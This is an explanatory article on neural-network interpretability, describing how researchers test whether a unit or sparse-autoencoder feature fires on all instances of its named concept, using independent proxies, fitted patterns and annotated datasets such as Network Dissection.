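# Testing whether a network unit fires on every instance of its concept: independent concept detectors and proxies

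## What a unit's strongest examples cannot show

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes many numbers for each one. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They usually pick one number, collect the passages on which it is highest, and name it after what those passages have in common. If the passages are about neuroscience, they call it a neuroscience neuron or a neuroscience feature. These passages cannot show whether the number rises on every passage about neuroscience, because they were all selected for having a high value. To check, a researcher needs to find neuroscience passages without using the number, then count how many of them have a value of zero.

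### Units and how researchers name them

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word *unit* for any part of a network that yields a single number and can have a meaning of its own. That number is the unit's activation, and the unit fires when its activation passes some threshold. The simplest unit is a neuron. Neurons are often hard to name because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

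A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to get around this problem. It takes the vector of activations $x$ from some point in the model and rewrites it as a weighted sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction from a large dictionary, $b$ is a constant vector, and $f_i(x)$ is the amount of direction $i$ in the input $x$. A *feature* is a dictionary direction together with its activation $f_i$. The SAE computes $f_i$ by taking a weighted sum of the components of $x$, adding a constant and setting any negative result to zero. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few active features, so most features are exactly zero on most tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and on average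 fewer than 300 were active on a token.

An SAE's features come without names. Templeton and colleagues presented each feature through examples drawn from the 20 text inputs that activated it most strongly. Nobody can read that much text for every feature in a dictionary, which typically holds between 16,384 and 262,144 features according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Researchers therefore show the activating examples to a language model and ask what they have in common, then ask a language model to grade the answer. Kim and colleagues describe this as a self-referential loop, because no outside record exists of what a feature tracks. The practice began with neurons. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* offered GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean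 that they accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", a narrower claim than accounting for most of its behaviour overall.

### What the examples leave out

In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a neuron fires on the dogs and the cat among six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The names "pet" and "animal" look equally good for this neuron because both fit all three pictures that excite it, and studying those three further cannot separate the names. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo are the evidence against "animal". Each is a *miss* for that label, meaning an instance of the concept on which the unit does not fire, and someone who collects only the strongest examples never sees them.

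Medical researchers call this gap verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level exceeds a cut-off such as 4 ng/ml, so they learn little about how many men below it have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that a study that verifies only positive results will overestimate the share of cases the test catches, because the missed cases never enter the count. Naming a unit from its top examples is like taking biopsies only from the men with the highest PSA levels.

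Sampling a unit's firings more widely, across activation levels and datasets, will lead to a better name for the unit, but it can't reveal the instances the unit misses, because every example in the sample is still a firing. The strongest firings don't represent the unit's firings as a whole. A feature that Bricken and colleagues identified with Arabic script was on Arabic text 98% of the time when strongly active, but only 25% of the time when barely active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that explanations scored significantly better when the explaining model was given examples from the whole range of activations instead of only the top. The strongest examples also depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined a neuron in BERT, an earlier language model, whose top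 sentences in one dataset suggested song titles. Its top sentences among 58,645 from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset had nothing to do with song titles.

Adding a few random inputs doesn't help much either. OpenAI's score measures how well GPT-4, given only the explanation, can predict the neuron's activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) points out that the score is based on ten text examples, five with top activations and five random. It gives the example of a hypothetical neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "year 2000 and 2001". Only an example containing "2001" can expose the error. If a share $p$ of texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random examples does is $1-(1-p)^5$, or roughly $5p$ when $p$ is small. If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance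 of exposing the error is about half a percent, even though the explanation is wrong about half of its own concept.

### Precision and sensitivity

Two quantities distinguish what a unit's strongest examples can show from what they cannot. Suppose a researcher runs a model over 1,000,000 tokens, marks each token in Arabic script, and records whether a unit fires on it.

| | Arabic script | Other text | Total |
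|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |
| Unit silent | 490 | 998,510 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,300 | 998,700 | 1,000,000 |

*Precision* is the share of the unit's firings that occur when the concept is present, P(concept | active). Here it is 810 out of 1,000, or 81%. *Sensitivity* is the share of the concept's instances on which the unit fires, P(active | concept). Here it is 810 out of 1,300, or 62%, and the other 490 Arabic tokens are misses. The *base rate* is the share of all tokens on which the concept is present, here 0.13%. Bricken and colleagues measured the base rate and the 81% for their Arabic-script feature. The count of 1,000 firings is made up, so the 62% only illustrates the arithmetic.

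The activating examples all come from the row of the table where the unit fires, and that row is enough to work out precision. Sensitivity also requires the number of Arabic tokens on which the unit was silent. A simple identity connects the quantities:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{precision} \times \frac{\text{firing rate}}{\text{base rate}}$$

The numbers above again give a sensitivity of 0.81 × 0.1% / 0.13% = 62%. If precision stayed at 81% but the unit fired 200 times per million tokens, its sensitivity would be 12%, and at 1,600 firings per million it would be above 99%. Someone reading 20 examples from each of these units could easily find them indistinguishable. The firing rate is easy to count, but calculating sensitivity also requires the base rate, which means finding the concept in text where the unit may well not fire.

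A researcher could look for misses by reading silent tokens at random. In the example, only about one silent token in 2,000 is Arabic, so each miss would take about 2,000 readings to find. The search therefore needs a procedure that can pick out the concept in a large body of text.

### Conflicting names for the same quantities

Papers define these words differently. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) defines *specificity* as the likelihood that a concept is present given that the feature fires, which is precision as defined above. In medicine, specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. The Arabic unit's specificity is 81% in Anthropic's sense and 99.98% in the medical sense (998,510 of 998,700 non-Arabic tokens). The medical measure is not very useful for rare concepts, because a unit that fired on 1,000 tokens, none of them Arabic, would still score 99.9%.

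*Precision* and *recall* are more confusing because some papers swap them. Recall usually means sensitivity, with the unit treated as a detector of the concept. Huang et al. and Oikarinen et al. instead treat the explanation as a prediction of when the unit will fire, and grade that prediction. Their recall is therefore the share of firings that the explanation covers, and their precision is the share of covered inputs on which the unit fires.

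| Quantity | Terms used here | Anthropic | Huang and colleagues (2023), Oikarinen and colleagues | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firings with the concept present | precision | specificity | recall | positive predictive value |
| Share of the concept's instances with the unit firing | sensitivity | sensitivity | precision | sensitivity |
| Share of inputs without the concept on which the unit is silent | no term | no term | no term | specificity |

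Huang and colleagues tested 300 of OpenAI's neuron explanations, all with scores of at least 0.8, and reported a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. Because of the swap, these figures mean that the neurons had an average sensitivity of 0.64 and a precision of 0.50. They did not fire on about a third of the test instances of their concepts, and half of their tested firings fell outside the concept. The paper's "Type I error" is a false alarm, as in ordinary statistics, but by the explanation, which predicts a firing that does not happen, so it counts as a miss for the neuron.

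Some papers define sensitivity without naming the concept. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines it as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a feature active on one text stays active on a paraphrase. These definitions remove bad names as a source of error, but a good result doesn't show that a name is right. The pet neuron would do well on new pictures of dogs and cats even though "animal" is the wrong label for it.

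### The four parts of a test

To measure a unit's sensitivity to a named concept, a researcher must choose a concept detector, a set of inputs, a firing rule and a statistic. Oikarinen and colleagues divide existing evaluations into much the same parts.

The *concept detector* decides whether the concept is present without looking at the unit's activations. It can be a formula, a set of human annotations or a language model that reads each passage. The test is informative because the detector is independent of the unit, and the medical literature describes several ways of losing that independence. Pavlou and colleagues use the term incorporation bias for studies in which the test being evaluated is part of the standard used to judge it, which inflates its apparent accuracy. A researcher makes this mistake by searching for instances of a concept among the passages where the unit fires. Diagnostic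 review bias arises when the person applying the standard already knows the test result and looks harder for disease in patients who tested positive. The same bias can arise when a judge sees the unit's firing tokens highlighted.

A detector can avoid both faults and still miss the same instances as the unit. Suppose the detector for neuroscience is a search for the word "brain", and the unit responds only to that word. The two will agree perfectly, and both will miss an article on the growth of axons that never uses it. Measured sensitivity will be 100%, though true sensitivity may be far lower. So a researcher has to consider whether the detector is likely to fail on the same inputs as the unit, in addition to building the detector without using the unit's activations.

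The *set of inputs* determines which quantities researchers can estimate. A large sample of ordinary text preserves the concept's base rate, but the concept is often too rare for such a sample, so researchers build a set with plenty of instances. They can still estimate sensitivity from that set if the instances are typical, but they can't calculate precision directly. Pavlou and colleagues make this point about studies that recruit patients and healthy controls separately, because the investigator sets the ratio of sick to healthy. If someone tested the Arabic unit on equal numbers of Arabic and other tokens, its sensitivity would remain about 62%, but its precision would appear to be 99.97%. Oikarinen and colleagues add that the inputs should not overlap with those used to name the unit, since a label can fit its own examples by accident.

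The *firing rule* turns an activation into a yes or no. For SAE features, the threshold is often zero. Raising it usually increases precision, since strong firings are more reliably on topic, but it can't increase sensitivity and may reduce it. The threshold should therefore be fixed in advance. Pavlou and colleagues warn that choosing a cut-off after seeing the results makes a test look better than it is, especially in small studies. The rule must also specify the span of text in which a firing counts. In its 2024 work, Anthropic gave a feature credit if it was active anywhere in a 128-token passage, which is far more lenient than requiring it to fire on each relevant token.

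The *statistic* summarises the comparison. Sensitivity is the most direct choice, but a unit that fired on every token would have a sensitivity of 100%, so sensitivity needs to be paired with precision or a similar measure. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 statistics and advise against relying on sensitivity or precision alone.

### Which quantity matters more

Bricken and colleagues set out to show both high precision and high sensitivity for their features, but they put more effort into precision because their main question was whether SAE features avoid the polysemanticity of neurons. A polysemantic unit fires on unrelated things, so all the evidence of its polysemanticity is in the inputs that make it fire. If a unit fires only in one rare and specific context, that rules out the usual form of polysemanticity. Misses don't affect this conclusion, because a unit that fires on half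 of all Arabic text and on nothing else still has one meaning.

There was also a practical reason to concentrate on precision. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues set out to show that each feature they examined in detail was precise and influenced the model's output. They found sensitivity harder to quantify rigorously, because it is difficult to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way. They also suspected that many features represent something narrower than their labels. If so, text chosen to fit the label would be an unfair test of the feature.

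The argument from polysemanticity holds for the question of whether a unit has a single meaning, but researchers seldom stop there. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature that appears to respond to harmful requests. If it fires on all harmful requests, tracing its effects inside the model shows how the model handles such requests in general. If it fires on only some of them, the tracing shows how the model handles those, and the model may process the rest differently. How far a finding about the unit applies to the concept it is named after therefore depends on the unit's sensitivity, and high precision cannot make up for low sensitivity.

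The gap is widest when someone draws a conclusion from a unit not firing. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for a specific feature's activation as one use of a good decomposition. Suppose a monitor reports no Arabic whenever the Arabic unit doesn't fire. It would be right on 99.95% of those tokens, but a monitor that always reported no Arabic would be right on 99.87% of all tokens. The first monitor would also miss 490 of the 1,300 Arabic tokens, and misses like these are the most serious failures in a monitor for harmful requests.

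Anthropic's researchers later moved some way towards this view. They found that several features highlighted in *Scaling Monosemanticity* did not fire on most text about their supposed concepts, and they advised more caution in describing features. They suggested that a feature's activations may be related to a concept without fully representing it.

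## Scores computed from the text itself: Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA and base64

Some concepts can be recognized from the characters in the text, so a short program can find them without using the unit. Arabic and Hebrew each have their own characters. A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Base64, which encodes binary data such as images as plain text, uses 64 characters: uppercase and lowercase letters, digits, "+" and "/". Bricken and colleagues built a detector for each of these four concepts and compared it with one feature from a 4,096-feature SAE they had trained on a one-layer language model. They call the detectors *proxies* because each computes a number that approximates the concept.

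### A likelihood ratio for each string

A proxy gives a string of text $s$ the following score:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the string in the context of interest, such as base64 data. The denominator is its probability in the training data as a whole. A score above zero means that the string is more probable in that context than in the training data overall. The score uses a logarithm because an active feature adds to the model's logits, the log-scale numbers from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. Bricken and colleagues therefore expected features to track log-likelihoods.

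To estimate $P(s)$, they multiply the frequencies of the tokens in the string:

$$P(s) = \prod_{t \in s} p(t)$$

The base64 proxy models the string as a random sequence of characters. A character has probability 1/64 if it belongs to the base64 alphabet and $10^{-10}$ if it doesn't, and $P(s \mid \text{base64})$ is the product over the characters. The DNA proxy works the same way, with a probability of 1/4 for each of the four letters. A single character from outside the alphabet therefore lowers the probability sharply.

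The activation at a token can depend on the tokens before it. The Arabic feature, for example, might fire more strongly towards the end of a long Arabic passage. So the proxy scores every run of tokens that ends at the current token and keeps the highest score. If the token is in a base64 string, one of these runs starts where the string starts, so ordinary text before the string doesn't lower the score. Like the model, the proxy doesn't use any later tokens.

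### Working out a score by hand

Suppose a text contains ":QgzA", which the model's tokenizer splits into ":", "Qg" and "zA". The token frequencies below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Token | Frequency in all text | Probability in base64 | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| : | 1 in 100 | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-8}$ | −18.4 |
| Qg | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 4,096 | 244 | 5.5 |
| zA | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 4,096 | 244 | 5.5 |
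| fr | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 4,096 | 12 | 2.5 |
| function | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in $64^8$ | $3.6 \times 10^{-11}$ | −24.1 |

"Qg" is two base64 characters, so its probability in base64 is 1/64 × 1/64, or 1 in 4,096. That is 244 times its frequency in all text, and the natural logarithm of 244 is 5.5. Three runs end at "zA". "zA" alone scores 5.5, and "QgzA" scores 5.5 + 5.5 = 11.0. Including the colon adds −18.4, so ":QgzA" scores −7.4. The proxy uses the highest of the three scores, 11.0.

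The table also shows that a short token can score high outside base64. Bricken and colleagues point out that "fr" occurs in base64 but is also an abbreviation for French. It would still score 2.5 in a list of language codes. A token made of two base64 characters scores above zero whenever it is rarer than 1 in 4,096, and many fragments of ordinary words are that rare.

Long tokens have the opposite problem. The eight-character token "ICAgICAg" is what base64 produces when it encodes six spaces in a row. If base64 strings were random, any particular sequence of eight characters would have a probability of about 1 in 281 trillion. The model's training data had 100 billion tokens, so even an eight-character token that appeared there only once would be too common to score above −7.9 by itself, although base64 tokens before it could raise the total. The proxy treats base64 as random, but real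 base64 often encodes text, which has regular patterns.

A long string can also affect the scores of the tokens after it. A run of ten tokens like "Qg" has a score of 55, and a colon after it would lower the score only to about 37. Unless runs have a maximum length, the proxy will keep marking tokens after the base64 has ended.

Short tokens cause much more trouble for DNA because its alphabet is so small. A three-letter token made of A, C, G and T scores above zero unless it accounts for more than one token in 64, and none is nearly that common. If "CAT" has a frequency of 1 in 100,000, it scores 7.4 even in a text about pets. Bricken and colleagues therefore consider only runs of at least two tokens for DNA. If "CAT" starts a line, the shortest run includes the line break before it. A line break with a frequency of 1 in 50 scores −19.1, which brings the total to −11.8. In a real sequence,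 the token before "CAT" would be something like "AGT", which raises the score. The rule still allows some errors, such as the film title "GATTACA" in capitals, which would pass if the tokenizer split it in two.

A score just above zero is weak evidence when the concept is rare. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a string is base64 equals the ratio multiplied by the base rate. If base64 made up 0.1% of all text (another invented figure), "fr" would have only about a 1.2% chance of being base64, despite its positive score. The same calculation gives "QgzA" an impossible probability of almost 6,000%, because it multiplies token frequencies as if tokens occurred independently. Base64 tokens come in clusters, so the product greatly underestimates how common "QgzA" is. The scores are useful for sorting strings, but they can't be read as probabilities.

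### Scripts and partial characters

An alphabet of equally likely letters would be a poor model of Arabic, so the script proxies start from the other direction. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, groups the characters of a script into blocks. It's easy to check whether a string's characters fall in the Arabic blocks, which include U+0600–U+06FF and U+0750–U+077F. This check gives $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$, and Bayes' rule converts it into the quantity that the score needs:

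$$P(s \mid \text{Arabic}) = \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)\, P(s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

When this goes into the score, $P(s)$ cancels out:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

Bricken and colleagues set $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if every character in the string is in an Arabic block and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. They estimate $P(\text{Arabic})$ by applying the same rule to a random sample of the data. With a base rate of 0.13%, a purely Arabic string scores 6.6 and any other string scores −16.4. The script scores therefore don't depend on token frequencies or the length of the string.

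Characters that the tokenizer splits need separate treatment. The letter ث, for example, becomes two tokens, \xd8 and \xab, neither of which is a complete character. For a token like this, Bricken and colleagues sampled random occurrences and used the share that came from Arabic script. If 2% of the occurrences of \xab are Arabic, its score is log(0.02/0.0013), or 2.7. The proxy keeps the highest score of any run, and \xab alone is one of the runs, so \xab would score at least 2.7 even inside a character from another script. With a cut-off of zero, a fragment passes if more than 0.13% of its uses are Arabic. An Arabic unit that correctly did not fire on such a token would be wrongly counted as missing an instance of Arabic.

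### What the comparison found

The Arabic feature has a precision of 81% when measured against the Arabic proxy. Most of its weakest activations were outside Arabic text. Counting them equally with strong activations overstates their importance, because strong activations affect the model's predictions more and most of the feature's total activation is on Arabic text.

Bricken and colleagues measured sensitivity with a correlation rather than a percentage. They converted the Arabic score to a yes or no, with the cutoff at zero, and found that its Pearson correlation with the feature's activation over 40 million tokens was 0.74. This doesn't mean that the feature fired on 74% of Arabic tokens, because the correlation falls both when a unit misses instances of its concept and when it fires on other things. They used correlation for the other three features too. They also matched each feature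 with the most similar feature from a second model, which had the same design and training data but a different random starting point.

| Concept | Correlation with the proxy | Correlation with the matching feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

All four features correlate more strongly with their counterparts in another network than with the proxies. The comparison favours the counterparts, because they were the best matches available and their activations can vary in strength along with the feature's, which a yes-or-no proxy can't do. Still, the base64 feature's correlation of 0.85 with its counterpart makes it unlikely that its 0.38 with the proxy reflects an erratic feature. Agreement between two networks doesn't show that either feature covers the whole concept, because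 both may fail to fire on the same tokens. Explaining a low correlation requires reading the cases where the unit and the proxy disagree.

Some of the disagreements for Arabic are real misses. In a random set of examples, the feature did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "ال" ("the") where a different Arabic feature did. The feature also tends to fire only on the last token of a character that the tokenizer has split. Whether its failure to fire on the first token is a miss depends on whether the researcher counts tokens or characters. If the tokenizer split every Arabic character in two and the feature fired only on the second half of each, its sensitivity would be 50% by token and 100% by character.

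Other disagreements come from the proxy. Spaces and most punctuation marks belong to no particular script, so the script proxies classify them as foreign even in the middle of an Arabic or Hebrew sentence, and firing on them lowers a unit's measured precision. Some of the Hebrew feature's strongest activations were on such characters. The Hebrew feature also had faults of its own. It fired weakly on text in other scripts, and some of its misses may have been on \xd7, the token that begins most split Hebrew characters.

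For DNA, the proxy was usually wrong when it disagreed with the feature. Bricken and colleagues looked at random examples from several activation levels and found that, in all but two of the disagreements, the feature had fired on DNA that the proxy's strict alphabet excluded. The proxy rejected sequences with spaces, such as the triplets "TGG AGT", and sequences with punctuation or missing letters. In the string "5'-TCT", where 5' is a conventional label for one end of a DNA strand, the feature fired on the characters just before the letters. Those characters aren't DNA, but DNA should come next, and the model predicted the following letters less well when the researchers switched the feature off. In the one example where the proxy fired and the feature didn't, the text was DNA, and the feature, which sometimes misses the first few tokens of a sequence, started firing on the next token.

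The base64 proxy had the opposite fault of being too broad, and Bricken and colleagues attributed its low correlation mostly to this. Hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F, score high on it because they look so unlike ordinary text, but the model has a separate feature for predicting them. The proxy compares base64 with text in general, so it can't distinguish base64 from other unusual strings. A score that compared base64 with hexadecimal would be more informative. Each hexadecimal character has a probability of 1/16 in random hexadecimal and 1/64 in random base64, so a string of ten such characters is about a million times more probable as hexadecimal. Bricken and colleagues had found the same kind of proxy helpful for hexadecimal and binary features, though they didn't use those proxies in the paper. The base64 feature also missed some real base64, since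 it didn't fire on single digits within base64 strings.

The DNA proxy is too narrow, so correct firings on spaced sequences count as false alarms and the feature's precision looks worse than it is. The test also can't measure the feature's sensitivity to those sequences, because the proxy never marks them. The base64 proxy is too broad, so the feature appears to miss many hexadecimal strings that aren't base64, which makes its sensitivity look worse than it is.

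### Easy cases and harder ones

Bricken and colleagues say that they "cherry-picked" these four features because they were easier to analyse. They note that a simple proxy would be hard to write for most of the features they found, such as one for text about fantasy games. For each context, they also mainly studied the feature that was most active in it, which is likely to be one of the most sensitive available. The results show how well the best of 4,096 features matches a concept that a program can recognise from its characters, but they provide little evidence about a typical feature with a label such as "fantasy games".

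Computed labels do work for more than scripts and codes. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looked for neurons that recur across GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points, then ran several hundred automated tests to classify them. Some of the labels came from the spelling of the token, such as whether it is in capitals or contains a digit. Others came from spaCy, a software package that marks parts of speech and grammatical roles. Each test measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation $v$ a yes-or-no label $y$ accounts for:

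$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of tokens with the label. For a yes-or-no label, this quantity equals the square of the Pearson correlation. The Arabic proxy, with a correlation of 0.74, therefore accounts for about 55% of the variance in the Arabic feature, and the DNA proxy, with a correlation of 0.80, accounts for 64% of the variance in the DNA feature.

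The tests in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* also show that results depend heavily on how a label is defined. A common word such as "on" can appear as four different tokens, with or without a capital and with or without a space in front. Neurons for the same word sometimes responded differently to these variants, so a detector that covered only one could hide misses on the others. When the researchers shifted the labels by one token, they found many neurons that respond to the previous token instead of the current one. With unshifted labels, such a neuron would seem to miss its concept almost every time. Grammatical labels picked out neurons for negation, plurals and verb forms. Topics were much harder to label by program, so the researchers relied on document sources and hand-labelled topics, and many interpretable neurons remained uncategorised.

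Proteins are well suited to computed labels because biologists write a protein's chain of amino acids as a string of letters. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied features from a model that predicts protein structure. They counted a feature as firing when it reached 60% of its maximum activation. For each feature, they found the amino acid on which it fired most often, then calculated what share of its firings were on that amino acid and what share of all instances of that amino acid made it fire. The second share is a sensitivity, though the label isn't fully independent of the feature, because they used the feature's firings to choose which amino acid to count.

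One of the features fired on histidine, but only in certain places. A language model that had seen its firings described it as responding to a motif, the sequence of amino acids histidine, arginine and aspartate. The data contained 23 of these motifs, and the feature fired on nine, a sensitivity of 39%. As a detector of histidine in general, it had a sensitivity of at most 18%, even after Jedryszek and Crook halved the firing threshold. In proteins that contain the motif, the only histidine it fired on was the motif's. The narrower label is therefore better, but the feature still missed 14 of the 23 motifs. Those misses could be detected because the definition of the motif doesn't depend on when the feature fires.

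### Patterns fitted to the unit's own firings

A program can also work out the rule from the unit's activations. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) starts from the 20 texts that activate a neuron most. In each text, the program finds the token with the highest activation, then adds the tokens before it one at a time until the activation reaches at least half its original value. Next it replaces each of these tokens with a meaningless padding token. If the activation falls sharply, the original token is part of the pattern. If not, any token may take its place. The program also uses a small language model to generate likely substitutes for the important tokens and keeps the ones that still activate the neuron. The result is a set of short phrases with gaps, which can be used to predict where the neuron fires in any text.

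*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses a simpler version on SAE features. It builds each pattern from a random sample of up to 16 of the feature's firings, then checks how many of another 16 the pattern covers. One motive was to catch explanations that are too broad. For example, the paper describes a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicts a firing on every "stop" gets a high score under OpenAI's method, even though the feature doesn't fire on most uses of the word. Checking every place where an explanation predicts a firing takes a lot of compute when the predictions come from GPT-4, but little when they come from a phrase with gaps.

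*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports precision and recall for the pattern rather than the feature. One pattern had a precision of 0.97, meaning the feature fired on 97% of the pattern's matches, and a recall of 0.56, meaning the pattern covered 56% of the feature's firings. For another feature, the pattern's precision was 0.06 and its recall was 0.05.

The 97% measures sensitivity to a pattern that the program had fitted to the feature itself. Suppose a unit fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop" but not on "won't stop". The program starts from "don't stop" and replaces "don't" with padding. The activation collapses, so the program keeps "don't" in the pattern. It does the same with "can't". "Won't stop" never enters the pattern, so the unit's failure to fire on it never counts as a miss. A detector for the negated use of "stop", written without looking at the unit, would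 count it. With a fitted pattern, misses can appear only where the pattern is too loose. A program that fitted a pattern to the histidine feature could have left out many of the 14 missed motifs in the same way.

Almost any unit will look sensitive when tested on near-verbatim copies of its own examples. As a baseline, Foote and colleagues stored each firing together with the five tokens before it and looked for exact repeats. In the first layer of their six-layer model, neurons fired on 97% of the repeats, but the repeats covered only 13% of the firings. The fitted patterns were looser. They covered 84% of the firings in that layer, and the neurons fired on 67% of the matches. In the last layer, the patterns covered 68% of the firings, and the neurons fired on 38% of the matches. Foote and colleagues tested each pattern on texts that they had not used to build it, but those texts came from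 the same top 20. The test therefore left out texts in which the neuron never fired, where many of its misses would be.

Fitted patterns are still a useful source of hypotheses. A researcher who sees "don't stop" and "can't stop" in a pattern can write a rule for negation in general and run it on new text. More recent patterns are closer to concepts. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) have a language model describe a feature in a small formal language, with separate elements for exact strings, for all the forms of a word and for categories such as colours or political titles. The descriptions have a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for one of the plain-English methods they tested. They are still based on the feature's ten strongest examples, so they can miss whatever those examples leave out. A simple program can search for the exact string "color",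 but it can't check everything these descriptions express, so Boggust and colleagues use a language model to decide whether a passage fits.

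## Annotated datasets and settings where the truth is known

A short program can recognise Arabic from its characters, but not a lamp in a photograph or the part of a protein that binds a metal. For concepts like these, researchers often rely on existing annotations. For example, someone has marked the lamps in a set of pictures, usually for another purpose, and the researcher runs the network on those pictures and compares the marks with a unit's activations. The annotators never saw the unit, so their labels are independent of it.

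An annotated dataset also limits the researcher to testing the concepts on the annotators' list. The annotators have also decided what a label applies to, such as a pixel, a whole image, a token or a document. That choice matters as much as the choice between tokens and characters did for Arabic. If a unit fires on the wheels of every car, and wheels make up 5% of a car's pixels, its sensitivity to cars is 100% by image and 5% by pixel. Annotators also mislabel some instances and miss others, and the test counts the concept as absent wherever they missed it.

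### Pixel labels in Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used this approach to name the units of image-classifying networks. They merged several existing datasets into Broden, which has labels for 584 kinds of object, 234 object parts, 32 materials and 11 colours, as well as scenes and textures. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and most of the others mark individual pixels.

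A unit in one of these networks produces a coarse grid of activations for each image. Bau and colleagues set each unit's firing threshold so that only the top 0.5% of its activations across the dataset exceed it. They enlarge the grid to the size of the image, mark the pixels above the threshold, and compare them with the pixels that the annotators labelled. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), with pixels counted over the whole dataset:

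$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels where the unit fires and the concept is present}}{\text{pixels where the unit fires or the concept is present}}$$

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts qualify, the unit takes the name of the one with the highest score.

The cut-off puts a ceiling on sensitivity. A unit that fires on 0.5% of pixels can't cover more than a tenth of a concept that occupies 5% of them, even if every firing lands on the concept. For any concept that covers at least 0.5% of pixels,

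$$\text{sensitivity} \leq \frac{0.005}{\text{base rate}}$$

The IoU has the same ceiling, because the union can't be smaller than the concept. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of pixels can't have a detector, since 0.005/0.125 is 0.04. These limits are approximate because enlarging the grid changes the share of pixels above the threshold, and because Bau and colleagues calculate each score only on images with labels in the same category, where the unit may fire more or less often than usual.

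Low sensitivity in this test may therefore come from the threshold rather than the unit. A unit could respond to every patch of sky, but only its responses to the brightest sky might fall in its top 0.5%. The minimum IoU of 0.04 is also easy to reach. If a concept covers 0.5% of pixels, a unit can reach that score by firing on 7.7% of the concept's pixels, with a precision of 7.7%. This overlap is far above chance, since two unrelated sets of that size would have an IoU of about 0.0025, but a "lamp detector" that meets the minimum can still miss more than nine-tenths of all lamp pixels.

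Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit can't score well if the concept it matches is missing from Broden's fixed list. They asked people whether each name described most of a unit's strongest image patches. In the first layer of the classifier AlexNet, people accepted 37% of the names from Broden and 82% of the names other people had written. In the fifth layer, the figures were 71% and 91%. Bau and colleagues attribute the low first-layer figure for Broden to its small supply of colours and textures.

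### Separate images for each label

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, used annotations to name neurons and then collected new images to test the names. They trained a network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms and streets, and studied a layer of 64 neurons near its output. For each neuron, they took the photographs that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. Annotators had already listed the objects in each photograph. The team then used a method called concept induction, in which a logic program used these lists to search about 2 million classes drawn from Wikipedia for a description that fitted the first group but not the second.

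To test a neuron's name, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for it and ran the results through the network. Neuron 1 was named "crosswalk", and 165 of 186 crosswalk images activated it, a sensitivity of 89%. The neuron also activated on 29% of the non-target images, which were the images found for the other names. They considered a name confirmed if at least 80% of its target images activated the neuron, regardless of how many non-target images did.

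| Neuron | Name | Target images that activate it | Non-target images that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | open fireplace, coffee table | 89% | 16% |
| 1 | crosswalk | 89% | 29% |
| 22 | skyscraper | 99% | 55% |
| 48 | road | 100% | 74% |
| 43 | central reservation | 96% | 85% |
| 6 | dishcloth, toaster | 16% | 39% |
| 20 | fire hydrant | 6% | 13% |

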